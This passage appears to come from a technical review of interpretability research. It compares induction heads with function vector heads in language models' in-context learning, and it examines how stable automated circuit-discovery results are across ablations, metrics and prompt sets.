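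Induction heads are selected by where they attend on random tokens, while function vector heads are selected by their effect on few-shot answers. This gives function vector heads an advantage when the two types are compared on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selecting and testing the heads, which prevents them from picking heads that matter only for the test tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. The comparison between induction heads and random heads doesn't have this problem.

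### Different heads with correlated scores

The 12 models were seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 12, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function vector scores. In the other five, between 5% and 15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

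But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads averaged around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function vector head would rank about 50th to 100th. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would also remove many function vector heads, and any loss of accuracy might come from losing those.

### Ablation with exclusion

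Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using 10-example prompts. They first ranked the heads by a single score. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. The effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

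They then repeated the test with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and took the next one on the list. When removing function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score.

With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it a lot, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. This may help explain why earlier studies of small models gave induction heads a larger role.

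By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind had about the same effect as removing random heads. Whether heads looked important could therefore depend on the measure, even when they were removed in the same way.

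Exclusion leaves any head that ranks near the top on both scores in place in both experiments, so the test measures only what the unshared heads of each type contribute. It can't show whether a shared head matters because of its induction, its function vector or both. The function vector heads left in place also have fairly high induction scores, so they may still do some induction after the other heads are ablated.

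### Changing the ablation

The main experiments used mean ablation, averaging each head's output over the few-shot tasks. This average keeps whatever a head outputs on every few-shot prompt and removes what identifies the task. Yin and Steinhardt also tried zero ablation and a third method they call random ablation. Few-shot accuracy still depended more on function vector heads with both methods.

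Their random ablation isn't the usual resampling, which keeps μ_A, the constant part of head A's output:

- ordinary resampling: μ_A + δ_A(x) becomes μ_A + δ_A(x′)
- random ablation: the output of head A becomes the output of a different head, B

Random ablation removes everything head A contributes, including μ_A, and inserts a signal that later layers don't normally receive from A. It is closer to zero ablation with some spoofing added. Agreement between the three methods is still good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the constant part of the heads' output, but it doesn't show what would happen under ordinary resampling. Yin and Steinhardt ran these checks on few-shot accuracy rather than the token-loss difference, and they don't say whether the checks used exclusion.

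*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) gives more detail on how such heads respond to zero and mean ablation. Wang tested three Pythia models on two tasks in which the model had to infer a rule from four labelled examples. Wang chose the candidate heads mainly by how their direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels, so they may differ from the heads that the usual score would select. Some of them supported the right answer (Wang calls these writers) and others opposed it (cancellers).

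Under both zero and mean ablation, removing the writers lowered the logit difference in all six combinations of model and task, and removing the cancellers raised it. In one combination, zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.25 and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both left it unchanged, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that none of these heads mattered.

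Accuracy was less consistent. Zeroing the writers lowered it every time, but mean-ablating them raised it on one of the two tasks, even though the average logit difference fell. This can happen when large drops on a few prompts lower the average while small increases on others turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Two readings of the same ablations

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from larger models, found that few-shot accuracy fell sharply, and concluded that these heads are essential for in-context pattern matching. Yin and Steinhardt argue that such results may come from removing heads that also carry function vectors, since earlier studies didn't control for the correlation between induction heads and function-vector heads.

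There is a good case that this doesn't explain all of Crosbie and Shutova's results. They removed only 1% to 3% of heads, where the overlap should be small if their models resemble Yin and Steinhardt's. Induction heads are also well suited to their main puzzles, because the right label was already in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for synthetic token sequences. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely hurt a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing the same number of random non-induction heads had little effect. One could also object to excluding heads that both do induction and carry a function vector from the ablation, because this assumes that their induction isn't what matters.

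Yin and Steinhardt have the stronger case on the broad claim. "Most in-context learning" must include tasks such as translation and opposites, where the answer usually isn't in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's puzzles provide little evidence about these tasks, and their results on ordinary classification tasks were less consistent. Attention knockout doesn't separate induction heads from function vector heads, because a function vector head may also need the earlier labels to identify the task. In Wang's experiments, the writer heads put 34% to 52% of their attention on the labels.

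The two findings are therefore compatible if each is limited to the tasks its researchers tested. Yin and Steinhardt's main result is an average over 19 tasks, so induction heads could still matter a lot on a few of them. To test the disagreement directly, researchers would need to score Crosbie and Shutova's heads for function vectors and repeat their puzzles with exclusion.

### A repeat in October 2026

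Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion design in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, using models they had trained themselves with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared an ordinary transformer with a grown model and a looped model. A grown model starts with four layers and gains more during training by duplicating some of its existing layers. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once on each input.

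All three 3-billion-parameter models showed the pattern Yin and Steinhardt found. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. When the researchers removed larger shares of heads, however, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary model on both measures. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore seems to depend partly on how it was built, though Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size.

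They also measured the damage at each position in ordinary text, which helps explain why the two metrics disagree. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing function vector heads stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads grew as the text went on, probably because there was more earlier text to copy from.

The token-loss difference cancels any damage that is equal at both positions. Suppose removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 at token 50 and 0.15 at token 500. The token-loss difference doesn't change in the first case and falls by 0.10 in the second, although the function vector heads mattered more at both positions. Similarly, in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing 9% of heads did more damage when they were function vector heads than when they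 were induction heads, even late in the text. A head can therefore be important for predicting text even if removing it has little effect on the token-loss difference.

The two metrics also moved in opposite directions during training. Few-shot performance improved in all the 3-billion-parameter models, but their token-loss difference fell because their predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones. Someone tracking only the token-loss difference would have concluded that the models were getting worse at in-context learning.

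Kapl and colleagues changed the ablation as well as the metric. For token loss, they replaced the heads' outputs at every position with averages from ordinary text. For few-shot tasks, they used averages from other few-shot tasks and replaced the outputs only from the last token of the prompt onwards. The induction heads could still work normally while the model processed the earlier tokens, including the examples, so the few-shot test may miss anything they contributed at that stage.

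### Do function vector heads begin as induction heads?

A weaker version of the broad claim is that models need induction heads to develop in-context learning, even if they rely on them less later. Yin and Steinhardt found some support for this in saved checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, then continued to improve.

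Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that some heads stop using once they learn a better one. Alternatively, these heads may do both, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, since some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and removing function vector heads with low induction scores still hurt few-shot accuracy.

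*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that have features of both types. The task was off-by-one addition, in which every example sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". With 16 examples, the model gave the expected wrong answer 86% of the time. After the researchers ablated six heads, it never did so and got every ordinary sum right. They think the wiring resembles an induction circuit, except that the heads pass on the instruction "add one" instead of a token. This is a single task, but it suggests that parts of the induction mechanism may be useful for more than copying. That would give some support to a broader role for induction-like wiring in in-context learning, but not to the claim that heads that copy tokens account for most of it.

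### Training a model not to copy

Ablating a trained model can't show whether it needed induction heads earlier in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a training method called Hapax. When a pair of neighbouring tokens repeats an earlier pair, Hapax ignores the loss on the second token. For example, if "Mrs" is followed by "D" twice, the model's prediction of the second "D" doesn't count towards the loss.

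The method also discourages copying in some cases. If "Potter" follows the second "Mrs" instead, the loss on "Potter" still counts, and a model that had copied "D" would predict "Potter" badly. Copying can therefore increase the counted loss but rarely reduces it.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the Hapax model's loss. They then separated few-shot tasks into extractive ones, where the answer is in the prompt's input, and abstractive ones, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

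| | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated random tokens (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Choosing the first of three listed words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |

For a third model, the researchers ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random. This model still copied at 93.5% at step 5,000. The reduction in copying therefore came from which tokens Hapax ignored, not how many.

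The results support the narrow claim, since a model with fewer and weaker induction heads was much worse at copying. They count against the idea that models need the usual burst of induction heads before they can learn abstractive tasks, because the Hapax model had no such burst and its average on these tasks was close to the ordinary model's. The result was similar for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the Hapax model scored 25.2% and the ordinarily trained model scored 23.0%.

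The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On sentiment classification, accuracy fell from 64.6% in the ordinary model to 17.4% in the Hapax model. Sentiment classification counts as abstractive because the label isn't in the sentence being judged. But the same label often appears in the examples, so avoiding repetition can prevent the model from giving it.

Şahin and colleagues therefore also tested prompts in which none of the examples had the correct answer as its label. The Hapax model then did better on average (22.1% compared with 15.1%), but not necessarily because it learned the tasks better. With only two possible labels, every example would show the wrong one, which favors a model that avoids repetition over one that copies.

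They also tested what the token-loss difference measures. In the ordinary model it rose suddenly early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found, while in the Hapax model it got worse. On only the tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So the jump that first linked induction heads to in-context learning seems to have mostly reflected copying.

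Hapax shows that a model can learn abstractive tasks with much less induction, but an ordinary model may still use induction to learn them. Hapax didn't eliminate copying. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random tokens was still about a third of the ordinary model's, a relative drop of 66%. A stricter version removed more of the copying but lowered the average on abstractive tasks to 10.9%. That version ignored more than half of all tokens, so the model may have lost other useful training.

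### Training a model to copy more

If induction heads drive in-context learning, strengthening them might improve few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise repeated a run of 20 random tokens, either in the same order or reversed. The exercises were common at first and gradually disappeared by the end of training. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

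The exercises did not consistently improve scores. Averages on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the best average with the exercises was 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for ordinary training. On a set of 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the models scored about the same at the two smaller sizes, and the model with ordinary training scored highest at the largest size.

This evidence against the broad claim is weaker than it first appears. The exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but at 1 billion parameters the ordinary model had higher induction scores, so the experiment didn't test the effect of stronger induction heads at that size. The exercises also replaced some natural text, and every model trained with them was worse at predicting ordinary text.

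Sabry and Belz then zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each layer, or a random head in each layer, and measured the relative change in score on the 19 tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary training, induction heads | Ordinary training, random heads | Same-order exercises, induction heads | Same-order exercises, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
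| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt more than removing random heads in every row, and hurt the ordinary models most. In the two smaller models, higher induction scores therefore went with less dependence on the highest-scoring heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying exercises created heads that could replace one another.

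These drops don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, who also found that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy before they excluded function vector heads from the ablation. Sabry and Belz didn't exclude those heads, and some of their 19 tasks only require choosing an item from a list, which a model can do by copying.

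## 2025–2026: repeated circuit searches under varied settings

In most experiments on induction heads, researchers chose heads by their attention patterns and then measured the effect of removing them. Automated circuit discovery reverses this order. A program searches the whole model for a small set of connections that preserves some behaviour, and that set is the finding. Three studies between October 2025 and August 2026 ran such searches many times with different prompts or settings. The sets varied widely in all three, but two of the studies reached different conclusions about whether different sets do the same job.

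### How a search works

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its components if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. ACDC tests the edges one at a time and discards any whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. This is slow in large models, so edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the normal and altered inputs. Other methods learn an on-off switch for each edge. All these methods need prompts, a way to replace removed edges, a metric and a cut-off, so each search involves most of the choices that Miller and colleagues listed.

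Researchers usually compare the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index of their edges. Suppose one circuit connects head A to head C and head B to head D, while another connects A to D and B to C. In both, C and D also connect to the output. The circuits share two of six edges, so their edge overlap is 0.33, but their head overlap is 1 because they contain the same four heads. A large difference in size also lowers the edge overlap. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit, their overlap is only 0.01.

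### A circuit as a statistical estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much the estimate varies between samples. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

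In the main test, they drew 100 datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit again on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They scored each circuit by its circuit error, the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Average edge overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set | 0.56 | 0.44 |
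| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The error in the last row isn't comparable with the others, because it leaves out subject-verb agreement, where Llama's circuits had the highest errors.

For a given model and task, the circuits' error usually varied much less than their edges did. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the Greater-Than prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits' error averaged 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but their average edge overlap was 0.42. Although their error was similar, the circuits may have failed on different prompts.

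Circuits were most stable for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, with an overlap of 1.00, but they usually consisted of a single edge. Seven of eight search settings found that edge, while the eighth found 21 other edges and had about the same error. On indirect objects, GPT-2 small's circuits had an overlap of 0.67 under resampling and nearly 0.9 with new or paraphrased prompts. Llama's agreement circuits were about as stable under resampling, at 0.66 and 0.69, even though they gave a different answer from the full model on at least three-quarters of prompts.

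Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task they tested this way meets that threshold, and its circuit has a single edge.

Changing the search settings had a similar effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, six of seven settings gave an error of 0.19 or 0.20. One of these six produced the most typical circuit, and the circuits from the other five overlapped with it by 0.09 to 0.57.

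However, the searches found some of the same edges more often than chance would explain. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, with several settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and seven of them appeared in more than 70% of the circuits.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation added noise. Their circuit searches all used EAP and its variants, which may be noisier than methods that test each edge directly.

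### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether different edge lists mean different mechanisms. The researchers used a copying task that an induction head can do. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model must then supply the target. For each condition, the researchers drew words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

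Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Most of the variation in the largest model had nothing to do with word frequency, since two searches on the same band overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the largest model copies rare and common words differently.

Several tests suggest that the different edge lists perform the same computation:

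- In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on the band used to find them and 86% on the others.
- The researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The added edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own.
- Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the all-condition edges lacked, except in the smallest model.

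Transfer was uneven in the largest model. Circuits found with more common words scored 71.7% on less common ones, compared with 92.1% in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the circuits for less common words had more edges. The pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for less common words weren't consistently larger.

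They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms in a model that has them. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, they confirmed with separate ablations that the two rules used different components. In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

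The evidence is weaker under other ablations. With resampling, one-band edges helped their own band more than the others by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The difference almost vanished under zero ablation, but the three largest models were near chance there, so there was little left to measure. With mean ablation, the difference rose to about 7 points in two models but wasn't statistically significant.

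The circuits for a given model tended to include the same copying heads. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 25 heads attended from the end of the prompt to the target word, as induction heads do, and all 25 were among the components shared by all five conditions. Previous-token heads were also much more common among the shared components than elsewhere. The connections between components were less consistent. In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

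### Mahale's grid of 15,840 specifications

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis much more widely but studied only GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Mahale combined different search objectives, ablations, ways of altering the prompts, metrics, thresholds, prompt sets and random seeds, all from published code. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the results describe the other 7,561.

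The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%. This is partly because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of pairs differed in size by a factor of 25 or more. Those pairs couldn't have overlapped by more than 4% even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. The median is therefore a poor guide to how much two circuits of similar size would overlap.

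Mahale also tested whether two analysts would give the same account of the model, as an auditor might expect under the EU's AI Act. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mostly used (early, middle or late) and how spread out it was. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, given for 41% of circuits, described a widely distributed mechanism in early layers. The second most common, given for 28%, described a sparse mechanism in late layers.

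Size accounts for much of this disagreement too. When Mahale removed the description of size from the statements and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, the statements differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore found some consistent structure. But the 27.1% includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which touched so much of the model that they always got the same statement. For smaller circuits, the statements differed in 34% to 58% of equal-sized pairs, though this comparison used a version that kept the description of size.

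No single choice explained the instability. Fixing the metric lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing the ablation lowered it only to 70.1%. But the metric accounted for under 1% of the variance in circuit size, while the combination of ablation and altered prompts accounted for 79%.

### Do the different circuits do the same thing?

Mahale's results can be read as a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

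κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²) even if their errors were unrelated, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concluded that they are functionally uncorrelated.

The two studies mostly compared different kinds of circuit. Every copying circuit recovered at least 80% of its model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were correct about 51% of the time, which is close to chance if the test is a choice between two names. Two circuits that can't do the task will naturally make unrelated errors.

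This argument doesn't cover Mahale's largest circuits, which reached 95% accuracy while kappa stayed below 0.05. But at that accuracy, kappa mainly reflects whether two circuits make their few errors on the same inputs. Those errors may depend on what the ablation substitutes for the rest of the model, even when both circuits normally reach the answer in the same way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual prompts in all but the smallest model. But circuits with those accuracies would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. The transfer tests are much stronger evidence. A transfer test restricted to Mahale's accurate circuits would address the disagreement more directly than another comparison of their errors.

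Mahale's results may have kept so many poor circuits because the threshold rejected specifications unevenly across metrics. It rejected 78% of those that used sufficiency, 68% that used logit difference and 63% that used KL divergence, but only 0.3% that used comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness usually measures how much damage removing a circuit does, so a few edges can score well even if they can't do the task alone. This metric made up 25% of the planned grid but 52% of the remaining circuits, so the overall percentages depend heavily on it.

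Neither study varied what the other did. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words in the prompts, so their results don't show that circuits found with different ablations or metrics are equivalent. They also used one model family and relied mainly on ACDC. Mahale varied many settings but tested only one model on one task, and had not yet run a planned second model.

### When errors cancel

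A search can also find a circuit that scores well by accident. Suppose ten parts of a model each raise an answer's logit by 1 and ten others each lower it by 1, so their effects cancel in the intact model. A search may keep three of the parts that raise the logit and remove all the others. The resulting circuit raises the logit by 3, although the full model doesn't raise it at all. A search that ablates thousands of edges at once can choose among many more opposing effects.

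One researcher tested this with a nonsense task in weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. The search used zero ablation to look for a circuit that output "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. It found one with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, each a single activation and much smaller than a head. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The extra nodes are some evidence that the nonsense circuit wasn't a natural part of the model, which couldn't be seen from its accuracy alone.

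Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with little in common. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for identifying indirect objects, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Each circuit scored 100% under zero ablation, and the two shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can perform one task through many separate mechanisms.

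Cancellation is another possible explanation. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the search has removed the edges that oppose it. The low score is also partly by design, because the search rewarded circuits whose removal did damage.

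Outperforming random circuits doesn't rule out cancelling errors. Every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found did better than 100 random edge sets of the same size, but those sets hadn't been optimised for the task. Running the same search on a nonsense task would be a fairer control. The team's transfer tests make it unlikely that errors cancelled only on the prompts used in the search. Cancellation could also be tested by removing random subsets of the edges outside the circuit instead of all of them, which should disrupt any accidental cancellation.

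Cancellation is less likely in most induction-head experiments. When a researcher removes five heads chosen by their attention patterns, opposing effects can still cancel, but no search picked those heads because their effects cancel.

### Why heads may look more stable than edges

The gap between edge lists and claims about induction heads has several possible causes, and researchers have tested only some of them.

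One issue is granularity, since two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently. To test how much this matters, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the components in the edges common to all conditions and restored all their outgoing connections. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. They think this inflates the circuit's score, which is fair when the claim is about particular edges. For a claim about components, the gain suggests that the circuit mostly lacked connections from components it already had. But these components made up roughly half or more of those in the full circuits, so this is a much weaker claim than that a few heads do the copying.

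Lists of components also overlap more by chance than lists of edges do. Two random sets of 10 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 have an expected overlap of about 0.04, compared with 0.003 for two random sets of 200 edges. A random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP block, so two such sets would have identical component lists.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ACDC with two gradient-based searches on ten pairs of prompts. In Gemma-3-12B, ACDC's components overlapped with those found by the other searches by 0.28 to 0.31, far more than its edges did. But the edges overlapped more relative to chance. The component overlap was 2.2 to 3.0 times a high estimate of chance, while the edge overlap was 6.6 to 24.5 times across the models and tasks tested.

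Lists of top-scoring heads can also agree because of how a program breaks ties between equal scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten heads in dense and weight-sparse models trained to predict steps in simple proofs. The lists overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties, but much less when the choice was random. Tie-breaking is less likely to affect lists of induction heads when a few heads score well above the rest.

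A second cause is that edges are selected by score, so a small change in the prompts can push an edge near the cut-off in or out of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by ranking the edges with EAP-IG, a different method from the one that selected them. Edges found in only one condition mostly ranked near or beyond the cut-off, while those found in all conditions ranked well inside it. This supports the explanation for edges. A list of induction heads also needs a cut-off, so heads near it could change in the same way.

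Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a remedy. They delete each prompt with probability p, repeat the search many times, and keep a component only if more than a share τ of the searches include it. With high statistical confidence, that decision then holds for any r changes to the set of prompts, where

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

With p and τ both at 0.9, each search uses about a tenth of the prompts, and the guarantee covers any four additions, deletions or substitutions. In GPT-2 small, the method matched or improved accuracy with up to 80% fewer edges. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the ablation or metric.

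The stability of edge lists could also depend on the task, but copying doesn't seem to produce unusually stable ones. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, two searches on the same frequency band overlapped by 0.39 for copying and 0.59 for subject-verb agreement. Overlap was also higher for agreement in the other four models. Mahale's grid covered only indirect objects, so its figures may not apply to either task.

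The studies also differ in how they identify circuits. When researchers choose induction heads by attention, changing the ablation can't change which heads they choose, so Xu's and Wang's agreement on the top two heads in Pythia 160M doesn't depend on their ablations. Their experiments tested whether removing a chosen set still impairs the model. Mahale tested whether a new search returns the same set, which is a harder test to pass.

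To separate this from granularity, researchers would need to search for heads by the effect of removing them, repeat the search with several ablations, and check whether the induction heads rank highest each time. The 25 copying heads in Pythia-1.4B are the closest evidence so far, because they were identified from their attention patterns, separately from the search that placed them in the circuits. But that search used only resampling, and the circuits included many other components.
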